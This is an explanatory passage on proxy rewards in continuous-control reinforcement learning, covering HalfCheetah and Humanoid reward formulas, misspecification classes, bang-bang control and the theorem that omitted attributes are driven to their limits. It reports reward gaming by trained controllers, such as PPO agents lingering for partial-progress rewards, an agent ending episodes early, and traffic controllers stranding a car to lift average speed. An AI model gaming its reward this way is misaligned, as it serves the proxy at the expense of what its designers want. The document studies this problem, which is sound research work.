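# Proxy rewards and omitted objectives in continuous-control reinforcement learning

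## What is a reward function in continuous control, and why is it a proxy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. In continuous control, the actions are real numbers, such as the torque at a robot's knee, the acceleration of a car or a dose of insulin, rather than choices from a short list, like the buttons in a video game. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to legged robots, driving, traffic control and blood-sugar control.

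The person who designs a reward function can rarely write down everything that matters, so the formula used in training is usually a proxy, a simpler stand-in for the real aim. A controller can score very well on the proxy while doing badly on the real aim.

### The parts of the problem

HalfCheetah, a standard test problem, simulates a runner with a torso, a front leg and a back leg that moves only forwards, backwards, up and down. The current version has six motors, one for each thigh, shin and foot, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page. The runner is not a model of any real machine. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the robot models in this family of tests to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic, though hundreds and perhaps thousands of papers have used them.

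A physics simulator calculates how forces move bodies, one small time step at a time. HalfCheetah runs on MuJoCo, a simulator that, according to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, specialises in jointed structures in contact with their surroundings.

The state is a complete description of the simulated world at one instant. For HalfCheetah, it consists of 18 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the movable parts. The controller observes 17 of them, because the default settings leave out the runner's position along the track. An action is a set of six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque command per motor. The controller chooses a new action every time step, which is 0.05 seconds. An episode is one complete attempt, which for HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 time steps, or 50 seconds, whatever happens to the runner. Each episode starts from a slightly different random position.

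The controller is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning researchers call the controller a policy and write it as $\pi$.

After every time step, the reward function outputs one number, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which may depend on the state before the action, the action, and the state after it. The return is the sum of these numbers over the episode. In HalfCheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques.

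The sum often gives later rewards less weight, a practice known as discounting. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. Murphy also gives a rule of thumb that $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ corresponds to a horizon of about $T$ steps. For HalfCheetah, a factor of 0.99 would mean a horizon of about 100 steps, or five seconds of a fifty-second run. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory course, notes that in practice people frequently aim for the undiscounted sum and use the discount factor only inside the learning algorithm.

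### The objective as a ranking of controllers

Starting positions vary and many controllers choose their actions partly at random, so one controller gets different returns in different episodes. Learning aims at the average, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode that controller $\pi$ produces, and setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the undiscounted sum of rewards. The mean return over a batch of episodes estimates $J(\pi)$, which cannot be observed directly.

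*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes $J$ as a way of ranking controllers. If $J(\pi_A) > J(\pi_B)$, then A is the better controller according to that $J$, and the best controllers are those with the highest $J$. A different reward generally puts the same controllers in a different order, with a different winner. Suppose one runner covers 300 metres in an episode and spends 200 units of effort, while another covers 250 metres and spends 80. If the return is distance alone, the first wins by 300 to 250. If it is distance minus half the effort, the second wins by 210 to 200.

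Only the relative sizes of the terms affect how such a formula ranks behaviors. Doubling every term doubles every return and keeps the ranking the same, but doubling only the effort term may reverse it.

*MLREF* (2026), a paper on writing reward functions with the help of language models, expresses the objective as $J(\pi; R)$, which makes its dependence on the reward explicit. As Knox and colleagues point out, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode are also part of the problem. The result also depends on the learning algorithm, which may never find the highest-ranked controller. *MLREF* therefore goes too far in stating that the choice of reward "entirely determines" the behaviour that training produces.

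Research on continuous control often uses two algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting experience with the current controller and adjusting that controller by a limited amount towards the actions that turned out better than expected. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) calls PPO the de facto standard for legged robots. PPO discards its data after each update, which is tolerable in a simulator but a drawback on a physical robot, where data is harder to collect. SAC stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, and it adds a bonus for randomness in the actions so that the controller keeps exploring.

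PPO and SAC can learn very different behavior from the same reward. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026), in *PPO vs. SAC*, used both to train a simulated two-armed space robot to bring each hand to a target at the right angle. Over five training runs, SAC's controllers succeeded 78.6% of the time on average and PPO's 7.4%. PPO tended to settle on controllers that lingered and collected the rewards for partial progress without completing the task. A bad result therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward function is at fault, since training may have produced a controller that earns much less reward than is possible.

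### True objective and proxy reward

The true objective is what the designer, or the people whom the controller affects, want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy reward is the reward that training uses in its place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a formal test of when the difference matters. Write $r$ for the true reward, $\hat r$ for the proxy, and $\pi^*_r$ and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ for the best controller under each. The proxy is misspecified in a given environment if

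$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r),$$

that is, if the proxy's best controller does worse on the true objective than the true objective's own best controller.

By this definition, a proxy can give the wrong reward at every step and still pass, provided that its best controller is also best under the true reward $r$. Whether a proxy passes also depends on the environment. Average speed may be a good proxy for travel time on a road without junctions and a poor one where cars have to merge. Applying the definition requires $r$, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume is unobservable, so researchers can run the test only in benchmarks where they have written a "true" reward themselves.

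HalfCheetah's documentation gives the goal as running forward as fast as possible, and when the task is used to test learning algorithms, the reward is close to the true objective. If an engineer used the same formula to train a delivery robot, it would be a proxy, because battery life, noise, the parcel and the people on the pavement would also matter.

### Four ways a proxy can go wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies into three classes: misweighting, ontological and scope. Papers still cite this scheme, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). A useful fourth class is omission, where the proxy simply leaves out an objective.

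Pan and colleagues explain their classes with a road traffic example, which can be extended to cover omission. Suppose a city can control some of the cars on its roads and wants short commutes without much acceleration, since hard acceleration burns fuel. Let $C$ be the average commute time over the whole city and $A$ a measure of how much the cars accelerate. The true reward is $-(C + wA)$, where the weight $w$ expresses how much the city cares about acceleration.

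| Fault | Proxy in place of $-(C + wA)$ | A bad outcome that can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights (misweighting) | $-(C + 0.1\,wA)$ | Cars accelerate hard to save a few seconds |
| A different quantity (ontological) | $V - wA$, where $V$ is average speed | Cars wait on a ramp so that the main road flows freely |
| Too narrow a scope | $-(C + wA)$, measured on highways only | Congestion moves to local streets |
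| Omission | $-C$ | Any amount of acceleration, for any saving of time |

The case of average speed is the least obvious of the four. Imagine 20 cars on a highway and one on the ramp. If the last car merges, everyone slows a little and all 21 travel at 22 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 continue at 25, and the average over all 21, counting the stationary one as zero, is 23.8. Stranding one driver raises the average. Commute time would have registered the problem at once, because the stranded driver never arrives. (The figures are invented, but Pan and colleagues found controllers that did this in simulation.)

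Pan and colleagues have no separate class for omission. They define misweighting as a case where the proxy and the true reward contain the same considerations at different relative importance, so a missing term does not fit there. When they built a pandemic-policy reward that left out political cost, they classified it as ontological. An omitted term is mathematically the same as a term with weight zero, but it is harder to notice than a low weight, which a colleague can see in the formula and question. Knox and colleagues include "missing attributes" among their eight checks on a reward function. Their example is a reward for progress towards the destination with no term for the passenger's experience. Two drives that make equal progress get equal returns, even if one throws the passenger about.

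The borders between the classes are not sharp. Even the "true" reward in the traffic example contains a proxy, because Pan and colleagues penalise acceleration to reduce carbon emissions, which they could in principle have counted directly. Not every fault does damage. Of the nine faulty proxies they built, five led to a drop in the true reward.

### Why designers use proxies anyway

What matters is often difficult or impossible to measure during training. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) observe that a designer cannot directly reward a car for minimising passenger discomfort and has to find a measurable variable to represent it. They suggest passenger satisfaction ratings, though Knox and colleagues had earlier noted that self-reports are biased and that surveying passengers after every ride might be too disruptive. For minimising collisions, Shi and Knox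 give the example of peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Both are easy to record, but they rise when a car swerves hard to avoid a cyclist and barely change when it rolls slowly into one. Sensors present a simpler case of the same problem. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) distinguishes a cheap sensor's readings from what a cleaning agent has actually accomplished, and bases the training reward on the readings.

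A true objective that is easy to measure may still be useless for learning, because it gives too little feedback. Suppose HalfCheetah's reward were 1 for crossing a distant finish line and 0 otherwise. An untrained controller would twitch near the start and every episode would return zero, leaving the algorithm no differences between attempts to learn from. Discounting makes this worse. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the last of 1,000 steps is multiplied by about 0.00004 when valued from the first step. Rewarding speed at every step avoids the problem. Knox and colleagues explain that driving has the same structure, since much of a trip's value comes from arriving, minutes or hours after the decisions that made it possible. Designers respond by adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. These extra rewards, known as reward shaping, are meant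 to guide learning rather than measure the outcome. Unless designers add them carefully, they can change which controller ranks first.

The third difficulty is that the designer may not fully know the true objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to specify exactly. The objectives that Knox and colleagues list for driving include progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. These are measured in different units, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and neighbours would weigh them differently.

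Even one item on that list can be hard to define. Knox and colleagues tried to define "progress to the destination", starting with the fraction of the route that the car completes. By this measure, a service that always stops exactly halfway gets the same average score, one half, as a service that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers much preferred the service that cancels, and concluded that the measure should perhaps depend on what being dropped at a given place is worth to the passenger. That value depends on the reason for the trip. A passenger going to a pharmacy might need urgent medicine or just want a snack, and the car is unlikely to have that information.

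## What behaviour does a simple reward for moving forward produce?

HalfCheetah's reward at each time step is

$$r_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{\Delta t} - 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{6} a_i^2,$$

where $x$ is the runner's position along the track, $\Delta t$ is the 0.05-second time step, and $a_i$ is the torque command to motor $i$. The fraction is the forward speed in metres per second, and the penalty for large torques is known as the control cost. Controllers that score well on this kind of formula run fast. They also tend to use very large torques and switch them abruptly, and occasionally they move in a posture that nobody intended.

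### The price of effort

No command can exceed 1 in size, so the control cost for all six motors is at most 0.6 per step. An extra 0.6 metres per second is therefore enough to offset the control cost of constant full torque at every joint. Raising all six commands from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.114 to the control cost per step, which an extra 0.12 metres per second more than offsets.

EnvPool, a software library that runs these tests, lists a reward threshold of 4,800 for HalfCheetah, or 4.8 per step. A controller that used full torque throughout would need to run at 5.4 metres per second to reach it, and the control cost would cancel a ninth of its forward reward. Halving every command would reduce the control cost by 0.45 per step, but total reward would fall if the runner slowed by more than 0.45 metres per second. For faster runners, the control cost is an even smaller share of forward reward.

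Older versions gave the control cost less weight. Duan, Chen and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 for HalfCheetah in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), so the control cost could not exceed 0.3 per step. Their best algorithm averaged a reward of about 4.3 per step, including poor attempts early in training. The weight is a matter of judgement, and the Farama Foundation advises people who load their own robot models to start at zero and raise it as needed. Its examples for two four-legged robots use 0.001 and 0.05.

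The formula has no term for posture, for how hard the feet hit the ground or for wear on the gears. Falling over costs only the speed that the runner loses, because a HalfCheetah episode never ends early. Smoothness is missing too, although the control cost may seem to cover it. Squaring removes the sign, so a motor that flips between −1 and 1 at every step, twenty times a second, costs exactly as much as one that stays at 1. (Squared commands are also a crude measure of energy, for which mechanical power, torque times joint speed, is better.)

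### The runner on its back

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), an essay by a robotics researcher, includes a video of a HalfCheetah that had learned to move forward while lying on its back. Irpan guesses that the controller first fell forward through random movement, and learned to do so consistently because it earned more reward than standing still. It would then have learned to backflip with one large burst of force, which earned slightly more. Once it was landing on its back every time, wriggling forward from there would have been easier to learn than getting up and running.

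The controller observes the torso's angle, but the reward depends only on position and torque. Two runners that cover the same distance with the same torques get the same return, even if one is upside down.

To see why training does not move on to something faster, take an invented example in which the runner earns 3 points per step on its back and could eventually earn 5 on its feet. In a 1,000-step episode, getting up takes 40 steps without forward progress, which loses 120 points. Running properly for the other 960 steps would gain 1,920. But the controller has never run on its feet, and its first attempts might earn only 1 point per step. An episode in which it gets up would then score about 2,000 points less than one in which it stays down. The algorithm learns from such comparisons, so it makes getting up less likely.

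Irpan calls this a poor local optimum, meaning a solution better than any nearby alternative but worse than the best one, and distinguishes it from reward hacking. That seems right if upright running is faster, because it would then earn more reward and the search failed to find it. The reward would be at fault if the runner were equally fast on its back, or if the designer needed it to carry something. The video shows only one run of one algorithm, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

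Duan and colleagues, who built one of the early benchmarks, warned that robots learning to walk could get stuck standing still or diving slowly forward, because the reward penalised effort and falling before they had made any progress.

### Survival bonuses and termination rules

Many walking tests end the episode when the robot falls, and some also give a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step before the fall. These details can affect the robot's behaviour as much as the reward for speed.

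Humanoid, a simulated person with 17 motors, is the clearest case. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page gives the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. With the current default settings, the reward is

$$r_t = 5 + 1.25\,v_t - 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{17} a_i^2 - \text{contact cost},$$

where $v_t$ is forward speed and the contact cost is a penalty for large contact forces. The 5 is the survival bonus. Since $5/1.25 = 4$, staying up for one step is worth as much as moving at 4 metres per second. The control cost hardly matters by comparison. Humanoid's commands lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so it cannot exceed 0.272 per step.

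An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds, or 15 seconds. Ignoring the two small costs, a humanoid that stands still for the whole episode earns 5,000, and one that walks at 1 metre per second earns 6,250, a quarter more. One that sprints at 4 metres per second earns 10 per step, but it has to stay up for 500 steps, or 30 metres, to match the one that stands still. Someone who read only the stated goal would probably not expect a humanoid that sprints 20 metres and falls to score lower than one that never moves.

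The bonus for staying up varies widely between tests. In the humanoid tasks of Duan and colleagues, where the stated goal was also to move forward as quickly as possible, the bonus was 0.2 per step and speed had a weight of 1, so staying up earned only as much reward as moving at 0.2 metres per second. Hopper, a one-legged robot, currently has a bonus of 1 and the same weight on speed, according to the Farama Foundation, so staying up earns as much as moving at 1 metre per second.

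The definition of a fall also affects which behaviour is rewarded. A Humanoid episode ends when the torso height leaves the range from 1 to 2 metres. A humanoid that runs bent double with its torso at 1.05 metres therefore collects the full bonus, and a leap that raises its torso above 2 metres counts as a fall.

A termination rule affects what an agent learns even without a bonus, because ending the episode forfeits all later rewards. Ending early is therefore a penalty if those rewards would have been positive, and a benefit if they would have been negative. Irpan reports a colleague's account of an agent that was learning to navigate a room. The episode ended without penalty if the agent left the permitted area. Negative rewards were common and positive ones hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. The account is second-hand, but the reasoning is sound, because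 the zero total from ending immediately is higher than the negative total from a long episode.

An algorithm may fail to learn to avoid ending an episode early, even when doing so loses reward. Duan and colleagues used a two-legged walker with a termination rule and no survival bonus. REINFORCE, an early and simple learning algorithm, tended to produce walkers that jumped forward and fell over, which earned a quick reward but forfeited the much larger one for walking steadily.

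The code doesn't always match the reward formula. In the previous version of Humanoid, a bug kept the contact cost at zero, so hard impacts were never penalised. Another bug gave the robot the survival bonus on every step, even when it counted as fallen. If a user also switched off the termination rule, a humanoid lying on the floor would have received the same bonus as one on its feet. The Farama Foundation says that correcting this made learning faster.

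### When extreme actions are optimal

Trained controllers often use actions at or near the limits of the allowed range. A controller that uses only the largest and smallest allowed actions is called a bang-bang controller. An ordinary thermostat is one, because it turns the heating fully on or fully off.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain the pattern with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard theorem about optimal control. Take a system with a single action $a$ between −1 and 1, whose state $s$ changes at the rate

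$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a.$$

The term $f(s)$ is what the system would do by itself, and $g(s)\,a$ is the effect of the action, which is proportional to the action's size. The aim is to maximise the total over time of $r(s) - c(a)$, a reward that depends on the state minus a penalty that depends on the action.

The theorem uses a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^{\top}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big).$$

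The vector $p$ has one number for each part of the state, which gives the future reward gained per unit of a small increase in that part. $H$ therefore adds the net reward at this instant to the future reward gained from the state's current change. According to the maximum principle, the best action at every instant maximizes $H$.

Only two terms in $H$ contain the action. Writing $\sigma = p^{\top} g(s)$ for the future value of one more unit of action, the problem at each instant is to choose $a$ to maximise

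$$\sigma a - c(a).$$

The answer depends on the cost.

With no cost term, only $\sigma a$ remains, which is linear in $a$ and so is highest at one end of the interval. The best action is 1 if $\sigma$ is positive and −1 if it is negative, however small $\sigma$ is.

**Absolute value, $c(a) = |a|$.** Each unit of action now adds a penalty of 1 in either direction. If $\sigma$ is between −1 and 1, the penalty for any nonzero action exceeds its gain, so the best action is 0. Outside that range, each further unit gains more than its penalty, so the best action is again an extreme. The controller therefore switches between full power and nothing, which is called bang-off-bang control.

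When the penalty is squared, $c(a) = a^2$, the penalty for a small increase in the action grows with the action. The derivative $\sigma - 2a$ is zero at $a = \sigma/2$, so the optimal action is $\sigma/2$, or the nearest limit if that is outside the range. Intermediate actions can now be optimal.

| Value of one more unit of action, $\sigma$ | Best action, no cost | Best action, cost $\lvert a\rvert$ | Best action, cost $a^2$ |
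|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A squared action cost with a small weight leaves plenty of room for extreme actions. HalfCheetah's cost is $0.1a^2$, so the best action is $\sigma/0.2$, where $\sigma$ is the reward gained per extra unit of command to a motor. This action reaches the limit as soon as $\sigma$ is 0.2. HalfCheetah earns 20 points per metre, so 0.2 points is one centimetre. Roughly speaking, full torque is the best choice if one more unit of command during a single step would carry the runner at least a centimetre further by the end of the episode.

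The derivation assumes continuous time and no randomness, although Seyde and colleagues say that similar results hold with random disturbances. It also does not determine the best action when $\sigma$ is exactly zero. Both gaps can matter in practice. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives the example of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, flying along the centre line of a narrow gate. A controller that can change its action only at fixed intervals may alternate between maximum and minimum thrust, which is inefficient. The paper's remedy is to let the controller also consider the midpoint between the two.

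### Controllers that can choose only extremes

If extreme actions are close to optimal, a controller restricted to them should do about as well as an ordinary one. Seyde and colleagues tested this on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks that includes making a cheetah run, making a humanoid walk and balancing a pole on a cart. Most of the tasks they chose had no action penalty.

A controller usually draws each action from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, whose centre and width the neural network can adjust. The researchers replaced the Gaussian with a choice between two values for each motor, the minimum and the maximum. They made this change in four quite different algorithms: PPO; SAC and MPO, which both reuse past experience; and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world from images.

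The two-valued controllers generally matched the Gaussian ones, but did worse where the reward included an action penalty, as the theory predicts. On one cart-and-pole task, for example, they could swing the pole up and keep it there, but still incurred the penalty for full force when a small force would have been enough. They also did worse with SAC on the cart-and-pole tasks and with DreamerV2 on a task of spinning an object with a finger, for reasons that probably have more to do with the algorithms.

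The researchers then found that Gaussian controllers trained with MPO relied heavily on the most extreme actions, even though they could choose any action in the range. This was especially true in the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. On the cart-and-pole task with an action penalty, the controller used extreme forces to swing the pole up and forces near zero to hold it there.

Two-valued controllers might do well because large actions cover more ground during training, which could help the algorithm discover good behaviour even if finer actions would be better in the end. To test this, the researchers trained new controllers, some Gaussian and some two-valued, to imitate an already trained Gaussian controller. The two-valued imitators had to round each of the original controller's actions to an extreme, but they did about as well as the Gaussian imitators on every task except Humanoid.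 On the other tasks, then, the original controller's intermediate actions can't have contributed much.

The two-valued controllers coped about as well as the Gaussian ones with noisy or delayed sensors and with changes in mass and friction, possibly because a heavy body smooths out abrupt changes in force. But these tests all took place in simulation, which does not include wear on gears, and Seyde and colleagues warn that bang-bang control can damage real systems.

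### Why action costs can backfire

Penalising large actions more heavily, the obvious remedy, can stop a controller from learning the task at all. Seyde and colleagues made versions of three tasks with sparse rewards, where the controller received no reward until it was already doing fairly well. They then added an action penalty of up to 0.5 per step. The Gaussian controllers ended with returns of about zero. Before a controller has found any reward, it is penalised for moving but not for keeping still, so it learns to keep still. The two-valued controllers solved the same tasks because they had no way to save effort and so kept moving until they found the reward.

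The damage was smaller with ordinary, frequent rewards. Penalties on the size of actions and on changes between successive actions made a walker and a quadruped move more gently and smoothly. But their gaits became only slightly more robust, and the quadruped scored lower on the original reward.

### How much depends on the algorithm

The theory explains which actions are best under a given reward, but research from 2026 suggests that a controller may also use extreme actions because of how the learning algorithm works.

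In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. In the standard set-up, which used a Gaussian distribution, 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. When they replaced the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which covers only the allowed range, the figure fell to 15%. The reward function was the same and the return was slightly higher, so the extreme commands were not necessary for a good score.

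They traced part of the effect to PPO's bonus for randomness. A Gaussian has no limits, so the algorithm has to squash each number it draws into the allowed range. Many implementations calculate the bonus before squashing. The bonus then rewards an ever wider spread, even though most of the extra spread ends up at the limits, and it doesn't keep the centre of the distribution away from them. If the implementation calculates the bonus afterwards, commands that pile up at the limits count as less random, and the centre moves inwards.

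| Bonus for randomness | Commands near a limit | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated before squashing | 71% | 13,829 |
| None | 30% | 16,011 |
| Calculated after squashing | 19% | 15,539 |

These are averages over three training runs. The controllers with the most extreme commands had the lowest returns. A second task, in which a simulated dog has to stand, produced the same order, with 46%, 24% and 5% of commands near a limit. Adding a direct penalty on the centre of the distribution reduced the dog's figure to 0.2%, with no clear change in return.

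The walking legs were rewarded for following a recorded human walk, and the dog for standing. Neither task rewards unlimited speed, so theory gives less reason to expect extreme actions there than in HalfCheetah. Extreme actions alone do not show that the reward favours them. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supports this. In one maze task with a humanoid, 0.7% of the action values were close to a limit under one learning method and 92.3% under another.

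On tasks where bang-bang control is optimal, agents seem to reach the action limits easily. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), ordinary SAC already used nearly maximal actions on such a task, and an attempt to push it further towards the limits did not help. The main difficulty was timing the switches from one extreme to the other.

### Smoother control without a lower return

If many extreme and jerky actions are unnecessary, it should be possible to remove them with little loss of performance. Several recent methods do so by adding a smoothness penalty to the learning algorithm without changing the reward. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise the difference between the controller's outputs at successive steps. The weight of the penalty starts at zero and rises steadily until the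 end of training, so the controller can learn the task first and smooth its movements later.

They tested this with PPO and SAC on five tasks, including Hopper and a four-legged robot called Ant. A score for rapid oscillation in the actions fell by 63% on average, and the return generally held steady or rose. With SAC on Ant, the average return was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 when the penalty increased gradually. The gradual penalty gave a higher return than either of two constant penalties in five of the six combinations of three robots and two algorithms. This fits the finding of Seyde and colleagues that penalties can obstruct exploration, and suggests that much of the harm comes from applying them too early.

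Other methods have had similar success. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) penalised jerk in the actions on four benchmark tasks and got the smoothest control of the variants they tried, with competitive returns. In a building's heating and ventilation system, smoother control reduced equipment switching by 60%. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) trained each action to agree with a prediction from the preceding state, and report smoother control and better performance than earlier methods.

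Ahn and colleagues also tested their controllers on a physical robot that had to move its gripper to a target. An ordinary PPO controller came within 10 centimetres of the target in every simulated trial, but in only about 8% of the trials on the real robot. The warning sign in simulation was the oscillation score, which was about 40 times as high for the ordinary controller as for the smoothed one.

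## Why are quantities left out of the reward often driven to extremes?

HalfCheetah's reward has no term for posture, foot impacts or wear on the gears. Training can still push these quantities far from where they started, even though the controller earns nothing for changing them. Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system that optimises only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The main reason is that the things a designer wants tend to compete for the same limited resources. If one of them earns no reward, the controller can give it up to get more of something that does.

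### A shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled this competition mathematically. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that matters. The true utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$. A cost function $C(s)$ also rises with every attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. This constraint represents a limited resource such as money, time or motor power. Once the resource runs out, improving one attribute means reducing another.

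The proxy depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, where $J < L$, and increases with each of those $J$. The optimiser can be almost any process that eventually maximises the proxy.

Theorem 1 is that if the state settles at some point $s^*$, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. The proof is a simple exchange. Suppose an omitted attribute $k$ is still above its bound at $s^*$. Reducing it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the cost, which leaves room to raise some rewarded attribute $j$ by a small amount $\delta$. The new state is

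$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon\, e_k + \delta\, e_j,$$

where $e_k$ and $e_j$ are vectors with a 1 in position $k$ or $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This state is possible, and its proxy value is higher, because the proxy includes $j$ but not $k$. So $s^*$ did not maximise the proxy, and the optimiser would not have settled there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content online, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The same arithmetic can describe a robot, although this version is only an illustration. Let the attributes be speed, economy, low wear and safety margin, each at least zero, with

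$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + s_4^2 \le 100, \qquad U = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4.$$

The best controller scores 5 on each of speed, economy, low wear and safety margin, for a true total of 20. If the reward includes only speed and economy, the controller that maximizes it scores $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ on each of those and 0 on low wear and safety margin, for a true total of 14.1. If the reward includes only speed, the true total is 10.

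The loss may not appear until late in training. Suppose the robot starts with 2 units each of speed and economy and 6 units each of low wear and safety margin. It gives up low wear and safety margin only when the budget requires it, and in equal amounts.

| Speed and economy, each | Low wear and safety margin, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
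| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises with the proxy in the first half of the table, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. The last step is the worst trade-off, losing 2 points of low wear and safety margin to gain 0.14 points of speed and economy. The proxy still rises at this step because it includes the gain in the rewarded attributes but not the loss in the omitted ones.

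Including every attribute in the reward does not solve the problem if the weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every attribute, as true utility does, but trade them off at different rates than true utility. They proved that for any point on the Pareto front, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some such proxy is maximized at that point. A restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could therefore still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

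In the robot example, a proxy that gives speed a weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 1 leads to a speed of 9.9 and about 1 of each other attribute. The true total is 12.8, lower than when the proxy omitted two attributes. Moderate errors do much less harm. Halving the weights on low wear and safety margin, instead of dropping them, gives a true total of 19.0. These figures depend on the shape of the budget. Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

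### How low can true utility go?

The damage to the example robot is limited because low wear and safety margin cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 covers attributes that can fall much further. It requires that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ be compact (closed and bounded). Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than $u$.

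Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when omitting attributes from the proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low. That is, for any level of utility and any proxy that omits an attribute, maximising the proxy will bring true utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with two attributes, $x$ and $y$, where possible states satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True utility is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$ alone. If $y$ cannot go below zero, maximising the proxy gives $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. If $y$ could fall to −100, the optimiser would lower it that far even though $x$ would rise only to 4.32, and true utility would be about −96.

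The condition tends to hold when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, given some further technical assumptions. Speed plausibly behaves like this, since going from 1 to 2 metres per second helps a delivery robot more than going from 9 to 10, and probably takes less power.

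Neth finds the condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it only shows what would happen if the lower bounds were low. In the example where $y$ stops at zero, ending at a true utility of 4.25 is an improvement from a start at $x = y = 2$, where true utility is 4, but a loss from a start at $x = y = 3$, where it is 6. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get, although omission can do harm in those cases too.

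Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The robot meets the condition if it starts with 4.5 of everything, a total of 18, because the best possible robot with no safety margin has a total of 17.3. This test seems more useful to a designer, who can judge for each omitted quantity whether any gain elsewhere would make up for losing all of it.

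### A waist stuck at its limit

Some quantities left out of the reward are best kept at intermediate values. The best angle for a joint, for example, is often near the middle of its range, but a controller may still push the joint to one end.

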